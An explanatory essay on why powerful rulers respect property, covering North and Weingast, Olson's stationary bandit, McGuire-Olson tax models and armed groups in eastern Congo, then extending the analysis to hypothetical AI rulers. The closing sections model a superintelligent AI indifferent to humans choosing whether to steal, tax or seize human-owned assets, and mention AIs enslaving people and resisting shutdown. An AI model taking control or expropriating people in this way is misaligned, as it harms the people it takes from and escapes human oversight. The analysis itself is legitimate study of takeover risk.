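# Why Powerful Rulers Respect Property, and Whether AI Rulers Would

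## The problem of a ruler strong enough to take everything

One of the oldest problems in political economy is that a ruler strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. Owners need someone who can catch thieves, evict squatters and make debtors pay. But a king with enough soldiers to clear the bandits off the roads also has enough to empty the merchants' warehouses, and no higher authority can stop him. Some rulers have seized property this way, but many others who were just as strong have left most of it with its owners, sometimes for generations, and it is not obvious why. Any person, group or system that can overpower everyone else in a territory raises the same problem.

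In *Constitutions and Commitment*, their study of seventeenth-century England, North and Weingast (1989) asked what stops a state with a "comparative advantage in coercion" from using violence to take the whole surplus, which is roughly everything people produce beyond what they need to keep producing. A weaker ruler would not solve the problem. North and Weingast note that in late medieval and early modern times, rulers who lost their advantage in force soon lost power, presumably to someone stronger.

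*Federalism, Chinese Style*, a 1994 paper by Weingast, Qian and Montinola on China's market reforms, describes the dilemma from the government's side. A government that wants markets has to be strong enough to enforce the rules and also able to make a credible commitment to obey them. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because the promiser will still gain from keeping it when the time comes, or cannot break it. Without one, a ruler's unlimited power keeps the country poor even before the ruler has taken anything, because a farmer who expects to lose an orchard does not plant it.

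### Protection from thieves and protection from the ruler

A property right is a claim to a thing, or to the income from it, that somebody makes other people respect. A woman who lives on a field and calls it hers possesses it, but she has a property right only if others, such as a court, the police or her neighbours, will act against anyone who drives her off.

Expropriation means taking property without the owner's consent and without full payment, whether by force or by changing the law. Changing the law is often more convenient. North and Weingast describe how the Stuart kings, short of money, took wealth by redefining rights in their own favour. Weingast and colleagues also count crushing taxes and printing money as methods of expropriation. Suppose a bond pays its owner 1,000 a year and the government prints money until prices have risen tenfold. The owner still has the bond and receives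 the 1,000, but that money now buys only what 100 used to.

Taxes blur the line between taking property and respecting it, since they usually pay for something the taxpayer gets back. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) nonetheless treats a dictator's taxes as theft on a regular schedule. For most purposes, how much the ruler takes and whether owners can predict it matter more than what the taking is called.

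Owners need protection both from each other and from the ruler. In *The New Comparative Economics*, Shleifer (2002) called protection against thieves and competitors "law and order" and limits on the government "rule of law". A government powerful enough to provide law and order may also be powerful enough to escape the rule of law. People sometimes knowingly accept that trade, and Shleifer points out that the public has often demanded a dictator when order was collapsing.

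*Unbundling Institutions* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2005) explains why owners can't protect themselves from the ruler by contract, as they do with everyone else. According to World Bank figures cited in the paper, enforcing a simple debt contract in the Dominican Republic took 495 days, against 50 in New Zealand, and cost more than four times the average yearly income. A lender can adapt to courts this bad by charging more interest or lending only to people whose reputation she knows. She has far less room to adapt to the state. Political power is what enforces all contracts, so no contract can restrict how that power is used in the future. If the ruler broke a signed promise to her, the ruler's own judges would decide what it was worth.

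Acemoglu and Johnson also tested whether limits on rulers and contract enforcement affect national wealth differently, using a sample of former European colonies. To isolate differences in contract enforcement they used the legal system each colonial power had imposed, and for limits on rulers they used death rates among potential European settlers and population density before colonisation. Countries with tighter limits on rulers had much higher incomes, more investment and more private credit. After accounting for those limits, they found that the quality of contract enforcement made no detectable difference to any of the three, though countries with poor enforcement had smaller stock markets.

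The inference holds only if settler deaths and old population patterns affect incomes today solely through the institutions they left behind, which is hard to check. The two economists' preferred measure of limits on rulers also covers only the executive, and they concede that it misses expropriation by legislatures and other elites. Still, the result fits the argument about contracts, which is that people can work around a bad court more easily than around a predatory government.

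### Promises that nobody enforces

With no court above the ruler, an agreement between ruler and subject lasts only as long as the ruler prefers to keep it. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing when everyone who could break it is better off keeping it. North and Weingast explain the idea using a loan to a king, and some invented numbers show when the king would repay such a loan and when he would default.

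Each year a merchant lends the king 100 coins. The king invests them, has 140 by the end of the year, and owes the merchant 110. If he pays, he keeps 30 and the merchant earns 10. If he refuses, he keeps all 140, and the merchant never lends to him again. If there were only one year, the king would refuse to pay. The merchant would expect this and not lend, so both men would lose a deal that would have made them richer.

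If the loan repeats every year, repaying it brings the king 30 coins this year and the prospect of 30 in every year after. The value of that prospect depends on his discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one coin due next year. With a discount factor of 0.9, 100 coins next year are worth 90 today, and 100 coins the year after are worth 81. The factor is lower if the king is impatient or may not be around to collect.

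An endless stream of 30 a year starting now is worth 30/(1 − δ), where δ is the king's discount factor. The king pays as long as this is at least 140, which requires δ to be about 0.79 or more. If he values next year 95 percent as much as this year and has a 95 percent chance of still being on the throne then, his discount factor is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Honest dealing is then worth about 308 to him, so he pays. The merchant earns 10 by lending and nothing by hoarding, so he also prefers to lend, and the arrangement is self-enforcing on both sides.

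Then a war breaks out, and the king's chance of surviving the year in power drops to 80 percent. His discount factor falls to 0.76, which lowers the value of honest dealing to 125. This is less than the 140 he can keep by not repaying the loan, so he defaults. His character and the terms of the loan are the same as before, but he is now less likely to stay in power long enough to benefit from future loans.

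North and Weingast think rulers often broke their promises in early modern Europe, where wars were frequent and increasingly expensive. A ruler whose survival was at stake heavily discounted the future, and they point to a long history of rulers who reneged under the fiscal strain of a major war. The evidence they cite suggests that medieval states mostly did build a reputation for paying their debts, but that reputation was least reliable when the sums were largest.

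Even when the stronger party is patient and will live a long time, the weaker one is safe only if it has something the stronger will keep wanting. The merchant can punish a king who doesn't repay him only by refusing to lend again. If the king strikes gold and no longer needs to borrow, he loses nothing later by defaulting, so he will default however much he cares about the future.

### Four explanations

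Explanations of why real rulers don't take everything fall into four groups. In Olson's theory of the stationary bandit, a ruler who expects to keep one territory for a long time takes only a share of its output, because people produce more when they can keep the rest. North and Weingast argue that a ruler can gain by accepting limits on his own power, because people lend and invest more when they can trust his promises. The theory of limited-access orders attributes security to a bargain among powerful groups, who refrain from fighting because they would lose their privileges if they fought. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people outside the elite win secure rights when they have enough power to make the elite share control of the state.

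### If the rulers were AIs

All four explanations come from the study of human rulers, most of whom needed human farmers, soldiers, lenders or clerks. Suppose instead that AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue tasks on their own over long stretches, control the weapons, keep the land registers and run the factories. Together they form the dominant coalition, the group with enough combined capacity for violence and organisation to set and enforce the rules. Humans contribute little labour, but they still own land, shares and bonds under laws made when humans were in charge. Most of them are rentiers, living on income from what they own.

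A retired teacher in such a world might own a house, some shares and a government bond. The house is hers as long as the land register lists her as the owner and someone will remove intruders. Her shares bring in money as long as the firm's managers, who are AIs, pay dividends and do not issue so many new shares to each other that hers become worthless. The bond has value as long as the treasury pays the interest in money that still buys something. She cannot force anyone to do these things. She could be ruined without anyone using force against her, and she could lose the shares and the bond but keep the house.

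No such coalition exists in December 2026. Humans command the armies, make the laws and own the companies that build AI. Marshall (2026) wrote in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* that the world is approaching a point where key decisions could pass from humans to machines. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry has largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governing bodies. He said people in the industry share the intuition that this future is inevitable but do not agree that it is good, and he urged his listeners to reject it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

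The leaders of AI companies argued about this in public in November 2026. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping people in charge. On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, contrasted their remarks with the reported view of some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wants to surrender human free will. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it finish a task such as driving a car.

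A handover of authority would not settle who owns what. Mills recalls a 2024 essay in which Amodei sketched one possible economy. In it, AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps on principles derived from human values. People's income would then depend on how the AIs judged them, whereas the retired teacher's income depends on the AIs continuing to honour old titles, whatever they think of her.

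Several things about the hypothetical case can vary, and the answer may well vary with them:

- There may be one AI or many. A single system has no rival to which owners could flee or appeal. Many systems might compete for human-owned capital, or need rules to keep the peace among themselves, but they might also agree to divide up what humans own.
- The AIs may or may not own property themselves. If they do, they have a use for courts and registers, though nothing guarantees that the same courts would protect humans.
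- Human labour may be worth nothing or merely worth little. Even a modest value gives the rulers something to lose when they ruin people.
- The change may be sudden or gradual. A gradual one leaves humans time to bargain while they still have power, and it also lets that power drain away without any single moment that calls for resistance.

If AIs cared about human owners for their own sake, their respect for property would need little explanation. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) uses a small game to examine what would happen if they did not. An AI that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, the humans can accept the loss or spend resources to punish the AI and take the zinc back.

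Thompson leaves the payoffs as letters, but numbers make the logic easier to see. Suppose the AI gains 5 from buying and 8 from stealing unpunished, but gets −3 if it steals and is punished. After a theft, the humans lose 4 if they do nothing and 2 if they punish it. They will therefore punish theft, and the AI, anticipating this, buys. Now suppose the humans would lose 6 if they punished. They would accept the loss of 4 instead, and the AI, anticipating this, would steal. The ability to punish therefore protects the humans only if using it would still be worthwhile after the theft.

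An AI that humans can punish is not yet a ruler. Thompson next removes the humans' ability to punish the AI, then their ability to escape to a rival AI, and finally the AI's long-term stake in what humans do. He finds that the humans do worse at each step but can still avoid the worst outcome. Once they can't punish the AI, though, every remaining protection in his model depends on what they produce. An AI that drives humans away or impoverishes them has less to take later, and as a last resort they can threaten to produce only enough to live on. But the humans in the hypothetical case own a great deal and produce very little. If machines dig the zinc, an AI that seizes the mine from its human owner will get as much zinc the next year as it would have without seizing it.

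## The stationary bandit: why a ruler with a lasting stake takes only part

The economist Mancur Olson found a reason for even a greedy ruler who answers to no law to limit what he takes. He came across it while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ran much of the country. A warlord would conquer territory with an armed band, appoint himself its lord, tax its people heavily and keep much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, stood out for how often he used his army against bandits, and he defeated the sizeable force of a roving bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. This puzzled Olson, because Feng stole from the same people year after year, while a roving bandit robbed them and left.

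### From roving to stationary bandits

A roving bandit loots a village and moves on. He has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next gang would take it. The villagers know this, so they grow little, and the bandits find little to steal. Suppose a village could grow 100 sacks of grain a year if it were safe and untaxed, but grows only 20 when gangs keep coming through. A gang that takes everything gets 20 sacks.

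Now one gang leader settles in the village, drives the other gangs away and announces that he will take 40 percent of each harvest. If the villagers believe him, they might grow 80 sacks. He gets 32 every year and they keep 48, so both he and the villagers are better off than before.

This man is Olson's stationary bandit. Settling down changes his incentives. He has to monopolise theft, because he can't tax a sack that someone else has stolen. He has to take his share at a known rate, or the villagers won't know whether planting is worth the trouble. He also benefits from forbidding murder and maiming, since the victims would be his taxpayers. And he will pay for public goods, such as flood defences that protect every field, whenever they bring him more in extra tax than they cost. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle.

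Olson thinks small groups can keep the peace without a ruler. Bands of 50 or 100 hunter-gatherers usually do so by agreement, because each family gets a noticeable part of the benefit. In a society of a million, someone who works to keep the peace bears the whole burden of that work but receives about a millionth of the benefit, so hardly anyone does it. In Olson's account, large societies got their governments from whoever could organise the most violence and found it profitable to stay.

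Olson calls the ruler's stake an encompassing interest, meaning a stake in a society's total output large enough that the holder loses noticeably when output falls. A villager in southern Italy made a similar case for monarchy to the political scientist Edward Banfield, arguing that the king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson agrees that a king has reason to maintain the country, but thinks the comparison makes kings look better than they are. Someone who owns one house has to compete with other landlords, whereas a king is more like someone who owns every house and all the labour in the country, and he will charge a monopolist's price for everything.

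### How much the ruler takes

In *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), Martin McGuire and Olson turned the argument into a model. Call the ruler's tax rate t and his spending on public goods G. Given that spending, the country could produce Y(G) if nobody paid tax. People produce less when they have to pay, so actual output is r(t)·Y(G), where r(t) is a fraction that equals 1 at a tax rate of zero and falls as the rate rises. The ruler wants to maximise what he collects minus what he spends:

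t · r(t) · Y(G) − G

A higher rate brings in more from each sack of grain but leaves fewer sacks to tax. The ruler raises the rate, t, until the two effects cancel out, when r + t·r′ = 0. Here r′, the slope of r, is negative and measures how fast output shrinks as the rate goes up. His best rate is therefore t* = −r/r′.

The easiest case to work through is r(t) = 1 − t, in which each extra percentage point of tax reduces output by one percent of its potential. The formula then gives t* = 1 − t*, so t* is one half. If the country could produce 100 sacks, people produce 50 at this rate and the ruler takes 25. At a rate of 60 percent, they would produce 40 and he would get 24. He stops at half only because a higher rate would bring him less.

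The ruler uses the same kind of calculation to decide how much to spend on public goods. One more coin of spending raises actual output by r·Y′(G), where Y′ is the gain in potential output, and he collects the fraction t of that. He stops when t·r·Y′ = 1, so the last coin he spends returns 1/t coins to society. With a tax rate of one half, he will dig a canal that returns three coins for every coin it costs, but not one that returns one and a half, even though the country would gain from it.

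Now suppose a group rules the country and its members also earn a living there. Before paying for public goods, they receive the tax plus their share F of after-tax market income, or t·r·Y + F·(1 − t)·r·Y. When a tax shrinks output, they lose both tax revenue and income from their own businesses. With r = 1 − t, their best rate is (1 − 2F)/(2 − 2F). A group that earns a third of market income chooses a rate of 1/4. The rate falls to zero at F = 1/2, so a group that earns half or more of market income takes nothing for itself and raises only enough tax to pay for public goods. McGuire and Olson call such a group "super-encompassing" and prove that it also provides the ideal amount of public goods.

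The table shows who gets what when potential output is 100, leaving public spending aside.

| Rulers' share of market income | Tax rate they choose | Actual output | Rulers' total income | Everyone else's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One third | 1/4 | 75 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| One half | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Other people do better when the rulers have businesses of their own. In the middle row, other people earn only two thirds of market income, yet they end up with 50% more than they would under a ruler who earns nothing in the market.

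Under Olson's reciprocal rule, a ruling interest stops taking more when the last dollar it takes lowers national income by one dollar divided by its total share of that income. A majority that receives four fifths of national income, three fifths by earning it and one fifth by transferring it from others, stops when the last dollar costs the country $1.25. A lobby whose members have one percent of national income continues until the last dollar costs the country $100. Small parties and lobbies have little reason to care what their gains cost everyone else, so Olson doesn't expect every democracy to take less than an autocrat would.

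Real governments do not behave as the model implies. Dourado, in *An Olsonian puzzle*, compared government spending with an index of democracy in 162 countries. He estimated that in a country of average wealth, a complete autocracy would spend about 24.5 percent of GDP and a complete democracy about 37.5 percent. The relationship had the same direction when he used tax burdens instead of spending.

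Higher taxes in democracies are not explained by the fact that much of this money goes to things voters want, such as schools and pensions, rather than to rulers. In the model, the autocrat already charges the rate that brings in the most revenue, so a democracy that only wanted to pay for schools should still not charge more than he does. A better explanation is that the revenue-maximising rate differs from place to place. People who trust a government may go on investing and declaring their income at tax rates that would make an autocrat's subjects hide their money. Autocrats can also take wealth in ways that don't show up as tax, such as printing money, and Olson assumed explicit taxation only to keep the argument simple. Both explanations are plausible, and both make the theory harder to test against official budgets.

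### Short horizons and uncertain heirs

Olson argues that a ruler who expects to lose power soon gains by seizing any convenient asset worth more than the tax it would yield over his remaining time in power. Suppose an orchard yields 50 coins a year in tax, but the ruler could seize it, fell the trees and sell the timber for 1,000. If he expects to last ten years, he would collect only 500 in tax, so he fells the trees. If he expects to last thirty years, he would collect 1,500, so he leaves the orchard alone, provided he values later coins as much as early ones. A ruler with little time left also gains by defaulting on his debts and printing money. Even a settled ruler behaves like a roving bandit if he has no reason to care about future output.

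The calculation changes if the ruler can keep the orchard running himself. He would then keep the old tax and gain the owner's income, so even a very patient ruler would profit from a seizure that nobody noticed. He is deterred because other owners do notice and plant fewer trees, which reduces his tax from orchards he never touched. Olson therefore expects a far-sighted ruler to try to convince his subjects that their assets are permanently safe, from him as well as from thieves.

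A ruler's time horizon, meaning how far ahead he counts gains and losses, can be shorter for one province than for the rest of his territory. A ruler who expects to stay in power for decades may still strip the wealth from a frontier province that he expects to lose in a war.

Every ruler dies, so it also matters what he thinks will happen afterwards. A king who wants to leave the country to his son has a reason to care about its condition after his own death. Olson remarks that subjects who called out "long live the king" had good cause to mean it. He thinks a king's concern for his heir helps explain why hereditary rule was so common, even though the king's son is unlikely to be the best person for the job. But succession under an absolute ruler is always uncertain, because anyone independent and strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one, so he cannot let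 anyone have that power.

Olson concludes that an autocrat's promises are never completely credible. Even if he is patient now, his subjects can't rule out that he or his successor will one day have a short time horizon. According to Olson, history has no example of a long unbroken series of absolute rulers who all respected property, and growth that starts under a capable dictator lasts through the rule of one or two dictators at most. England's Parliament addressed this problem after 1688 by limiting the king's power.

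Olson and three co-authors looked for the effect of rulers' time horizons in data on autocrats in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996). Nobody can observe how long a ruler expects to last, so they used how long he had already been in power. Records of coups between 1948 and 1982 gave some support for this substitute. Autocrats faced a 32 percent chance of a coup attempt in their first year and 20 percent in their second, but less than 10 percent in most years after the sixth. They measured how safe property was with six indicators, including inflation, ratings that consultancies sold to foreign investors, and the share of a country's money that people kept in banks rather than in cash.

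Among autocrats, the team found that longer rule went with safer property on all six indicators, though only three of the links were statistically significant. When they compared each country with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as culture, five of the six were significant. In democracies, a leader's time in office made much less difference, as one would expect if courts and legislatures protect property there.

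The effects were modest. In a country with an income of $2,500 per person, the predicted score on a 50-point index of safety for investors rose from about 17 when an autocrat had ruled for two years to about 20 when he had ruled for 25. The predicted score was about 6 for a two-year-old democracy and about 20 for a 25-year-old one.

Rulers who respect property might last longer, which would produce the same pattern. Clague and colleagues checked whether a ruler's tenure a year later explained respect for property better than his tenure a year earlier, and found no sign of this. But when they used the ruler's age on taking power and his predecessor's time in office to isolate the effect of tenure, the results were mixed, and for one indicator the effect was statistically significant in the wrong direction. Their sample also left out most communist countries, which had some of the longest-serving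 autocrats of the twentieth century.

Research on monarchies fits what Olson wrote about heirs. *Property rights in dictatorships* compares kings with generals and party bosses, finds that property is relatively safe under kings, and attributes this to dynastic succession. Guillén (2020), in *Symbolic Unity, Dynastic Continuity, and Countervailing Power*, likewise argued from data on 137 countries between 1900 and 2010 that monarchies protect property better than republics do. But monarchies differ from other states in many ways besides having heirs, so it is hard to know how much of the difference is due to the time horizon.

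### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Much more recent evidence comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government lost control of large areas during the 1990s. Armed groups took over many of these areas, and some of the groups have settled down and behave a lot like small states. In 2017 one of them, the NDC-R, had about 2,400 fighters and administrators and controlled 108 villages. It ran a census so that it could collect a monthly poll tax, and it charged businesses 10 percent of their turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the government's.

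*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) studies when such groups settle and start to tax. No statistics existed, so his team spent a week in each of 239 villages, serving 411 mines in total, and reconstructed who had controlled and taxed them in every year from 1995 to 2013. They trained village elders and people from the mines to compile a local history and interviewed households in private. They spent much of the week comparing the two sets of answers, because memories going back that far are bound to contain mistakes.

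Two jumps in world prices gave him something close to an experiment, because armed groups in Congo had little or no influence on either price. In 2000 Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which needed coltan, a mineral that people mine by hand in eastern Congo. Speculation drove the price of coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram, and the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold began to climb steeply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe place to put their money, and by 2012 it was up to six times as high as before.

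Gold is easier for a miner to hide than coltan. A coltan miner digs up about 20 kilograms a day, and someone has to carry it out in sacks past whoever controls the road. A gold miner finds one to ten grams a day, and miners often swallow it.

When coltan became valuable, armed groups first fought over it. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, against 25 points in gold areas. But armed groups also settled at the mines. Each time the coltan price nearly tripled (a one-unit rise in its logarithm), an armed group was about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a monopoly of violence at a coltan mine. The likelihood that a group taxed the coltan leaving the mine rose by about 6 points, as did the likelihood that it provided security there. The effect came mainly from mines near airstrips, where traders could fly the coltan out.

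Gold had a different effect because miners could swallow it, which made taxing it at roadblocks pointless. As its price rose, armed groups settled in the villages where the miners' families lived and spent the money. For the same proportional rise in price, they were 12 percentage points more likely to control such a village and 15 percentage points more likely to protect it. They sold work permits for the mines, taxed the food markets and built an administration to collect the money. In both cases, armed groups settled where they could take a share of what people produced, much as Olson would have expected.

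Whether villagers gained depended on who the bandit was. Sánchez de la Sierra measured prosperity by cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Villages under a local militia scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on this index than they would have with no stationary bandit, and villages under Congolese army units running private protection rackets scored 0.32 higher. Armed groups from outside the area brought no detectable improvement. He found the same difference between militias and outside groups when he used withdrawals after a 2003 peace agreement to isolate the effect of an armed group's presence.

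This is a little awkward for Olson's theory, in which the bandit makes people better off purely out of self-interest. In Sánchez de la Sierra's model, an armed group cares about both its revenue and the villagers, and its concern for the villagers seems to have mattered. But a village with no stationary bandit usually had a traditional chief, so an outside group may have had less order to add than Feng did. The new rulers pushed the chief aside in 55 percent of cases.

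The same region also offers a direct test of what happens when a bandit's horizon shrinks. The FDLR, a Hutu-led armed group originally from Rwanda, had taxed, administered and protected villages in one large chiefdom. *On the Ends of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, 2021) describes how an operation by 30,000 Congolese and UN soldiers broke up the group's bases there in 2009. The fighters could no longer collect taxes regularly but could still raid, and they began violently plundering the villages they had protected. The published version, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2025), concludes that the government had inadvertently encouraged rebels to plunder people they had preferred to tax.

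Some of that violence may have been revenge. But the switch from taxing to looting is what Olson's rule implies, and it is hard to explain by the armed group's character, since they had been taxing the same villages shortly before.

### Rulers who are afraid of prosperity

Olson assumes that a ruler wants revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?*, doubts that some of the most important rulers did. Stalin and Mao were clearly stationary bandits, but Cowen suggests that they were maximising personal power, or something stranger, rather than revenue.

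Olson's article contains part of a reply. He thought that most of the damage autocrats do comes from their appetite for armies, prestige and territory, all of which cost money. In a note on Stalin, he argued that Soviet methods captured a larger share of output for the regime's own purposes than any other kind of regime had, and that this was how the Soviet Union became a superpower. On this reading, Stalin did maximise revenue and spent it on weapons. The reply works for any ruler who needs a productive population to pay for his ambitions, but not for one who would keep his subjects poor to stop them becoming a threat. Cowen also raises the possibility that a bandit with a lot to lose may resist liberalisation harder, for fear that a richer and freer society will overthrow him.

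Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, modelled an elite that fears losing power. Each year the elite decides how much to spend on infrastructure. It gets part of the gain when better infrastructure makes the country richer, but the same infrastructure helps people outside the elite organise and take over. The elite therefore builds less than it would if its position were safe.

In this model, patience can make things worse by leading a ruler to reject an improvement that would raise his revenue. Suppose a ruler collects 50 coins a year and has a 95 percent chance of staying in power each year. A free road would raise his revenue to 60 coins but lower that chance to 92 percent. If he values next year's coins half as much as this year's, his expected income is worth about 95 coins without the road and 111 with it, so he accepts the road. If he values next year's coins at 95 percent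 of this year's, the figures are about 513 and 476, and he turns it down because he gives more weight to the future income he would lose if he were overthrown.

A bigger stake in the economy also has opposing effects, since it gives the elite more reason to build infrastructure and more reason to cling to power. Robinson finds that the first effect, which is Olson's, is sure to outweigh the second only when the elite's share is so small that outsiders wouldn't take power even if they had the chance. Natural resources make matters worse, because they raise the value of holding power without making infrastructure more productive. He uses this to explain why many resource-rich African countries had worse economic policies after independence than South Korea or Taiwan.

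He also extends the model so that outsiders can use their own wealth to contest power and the elite can redistribute property. If outsiders can do little to affect the elite's hold on power, the elite will seize their assets. It will hand some assets over to them if they pose a serious challenge, as the governments of South Korea and Taiwan did with land when they feared a communist uprising.

Park (2024) reaches a similar result by a different argument in *A Theory of Developmental Dictatorship*. The dictator of a poor country invests because there is little to extract yet. Growth creates skilled jobs, parents educate their children to get them, and educated people are more likely to join a movement for democracy. Eventually the dictator decides further growth is too dangerous and cuts investment. In Park's model, dictators who look further ahead end up with less developed economies, which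 is the opposite of what Olson predicted.

Robinson argues that neither the size of rulers' stakes nor the length of their horizons fits the record of predatory governments. This seems to contradict the finding by Clague and colleagues that property becomes safer the longer an autocrat rules. Both could be right, since Clague's team measured the safety of property and contracts, while Robinson was mainly writing about roads and other public investment. A ruler may leave merchants' warehouses alone and still refuse to build them a port. If a richer population doesn't threaten the ruler, Robinson's model gives the same result as Olson's.

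### What the theory needs

Leaving aside rulers who fear their subjects' wealth, a stationary bandit will hold back only under four conditions:

- **He has a monopoly of force.** If other gangs can still raid the territory, whatever he leaves behind goes to them, and owners gain little from his restraint.
- **He has a long horizon.** He must expect to keep this particular territory, and owners must believe that he expects to. A ruler who secretly plans to stay for forty years gets no extra harvest out of it if everyone thinks he will be gone by spring.
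- **He has a share in output.** His income has to rise and fall with what people produce. If he lives on foreign aid, a bad harvest costs him nothing.
- **Output falls when owners fear seizure.** Owners must respond to the threat by working or investing less, and the ruler must be unable to make up the loss without them.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook because it has nearly always held. In the model's notation, r(t) must fall as t rises. Robinson points out in a footnote that if taxes did not discourage production, McGuire and Olson's ruler would set the rate at 100 percent. The ruler would still supply public goods, and very efficiently, since he would own everything they produced.

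Some rulers have seized property as if the economy did not need its owners. Idi Amin carried out mass expropriations in Uganda in the 1970s, and Mobutu did the same in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) in 1973 and 1974. Both economies collapsed afterwards. Robinson thinks this was probably because the people who lost their property had skills that the economy could not do without.

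## What becomes of the bandit's restraint when human labour is not needed

Thompson asks how much of Olson's logic would still hold under a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. The AI in his models is indifferent to humans and, in the harder cases, too strong for any government to punish. He argues that it would usually stop short of taking everything, contrary to what many writers on AI risk expect, because it would lose income by ruining the people it takes from. Feng Yu-hsiang held back for the same reason. This argument is doubtful when people own a great deal but produce very little.

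### Four games between humans and an AI

In the zinc game, a credible threat of punishment makes the AI buy instead of steal. The other three games assume that punishment never works.

Suppose several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and humans can move between territories. An AI that steals everything gets a large haul this year, S. Some people then leave for a rival's territory and take part of their mining capacity with them, so the AI gets a smaller amount, s, every later year. It can instead skim, taking an amount T each year that is low enough for people to stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", because the AIs compete for people by stealing less from them.

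If people can't leave, because the AIs collude or one of them is far stronger than the rest, the AI can still choose between stealing everything and taking a regular share as a tax. After a total theft, people have little reason to mine more zinc, so the AI's takings fall to s, just as they do when people flee. Both games therefore lead to the same condition.

Let δ be the AI's discount factor. Taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI prefers to tax, or is at least indifferent, when

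T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The AI taxes rather than steals if the extra amount it could grab this year is no more than the present value of the tax it would lose in all later years. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, then 90δ must be at least 60, so the AI taxes if its discount factor δ is about 0.67 or more. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190, while at 0.5 taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110.

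Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. He therefore worries about proposals to build AIs that care only about the near future. Supporters of these proposals hope that such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown, but one that became powerful anyway would have more reason to take everything at once. By the same reasoning, he expects that a patient AI that enslaved people would feed, heal and educate them as far as this raised their output.

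In the last game the AI has only one chance to steal, perhaps because many AIs have weak control over the same zinc. If people mine a lot, it takes everything. They therefore mine only what they need for themselves and offer to mine more if the AI pays in advance. Suppose the purchased zinc would be worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and it could earn 40 now by doing something else. The AI pays if its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.8. If it is less patient, it ignores people and they stay at subsistence. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. The game ends when people deliver the zinc, so the model leaves out the possibility that the AI comes back to take the payment.

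Thompson concludes that an AI would engage in full predation only if humans could not credibly threaten to punish it, they had nowhere to flee, and the AI was short-sighted.

### If the mine runs without its owner

Thompson's conclusion also requires s to be well below T, meaning that an AI that steals everything must find much less to take the following year. He defends this assumption in a footnote on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by leaving a task to someone who is worse at it if you have a better use for your time.

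Suppose an AI can spend an hour of machine time either mining 100 kilograms of zinc or doing engineering worth 1,000 coins. A person can mine only one kilogram in an hour, but the AI gives up 10 coins' worth of engineering for each kilogram it mines. It therefore does better to leave the mining to people, as long as a kilogram from them costs it less than 10 coins.

The example assumes that machine time is scarce. If the AI can build and run another mining robot for 2 coins an hour, and that robot also digs 100 kilograms an hour, each kilogram costs the AI 0.02 coins, and an hour of human mining is worth no more than that. Trade may still benefit both sides, but nobody could live on the pay. And if the field that feeds the miner would earn more if it were covered in solar panels, the AI gains by taking it.

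Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, raises a similar possibility in an extreme scenario that he treats as a tail risk. Replacing humans with AI and robots could become the more efficient use of energy, even in work where humans have a comparative advantage. He adds that people's productivity might collapse, because those who can't compete with AI may stop investing in skills, and the next generation would have fewer successful people to learn from.

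Comparative advantage also applies only to the work people do, so it gives the AI no reason to let them keep what they own. If machines dig the zinc, stealing the mine need not reduce output. The table keeps S at 100 and T at 40 and shows how patient the AI must be, as s rises, to prefer taxing.

| Yearly takings after the theft (s) | Discount factor needed for taxing |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
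| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | None below 1 is enough |

Once s reaches T, S − s is no bigger than S − T, so multiplying S − s by a number below 1 can't satisfy the condition. If the AI runs the mine as well as it was run before, s is 100, so stealing brings in 100 a year for ever, compared with 40 from taxing.

Thompson mentions in another footnote that s could also fall because theft permanently destroys productive capacity. That could happen if AIs had to fight for the mine. But if they already operate the mine and keep the land register, they can take it by changing an entry, without stopping the machines.

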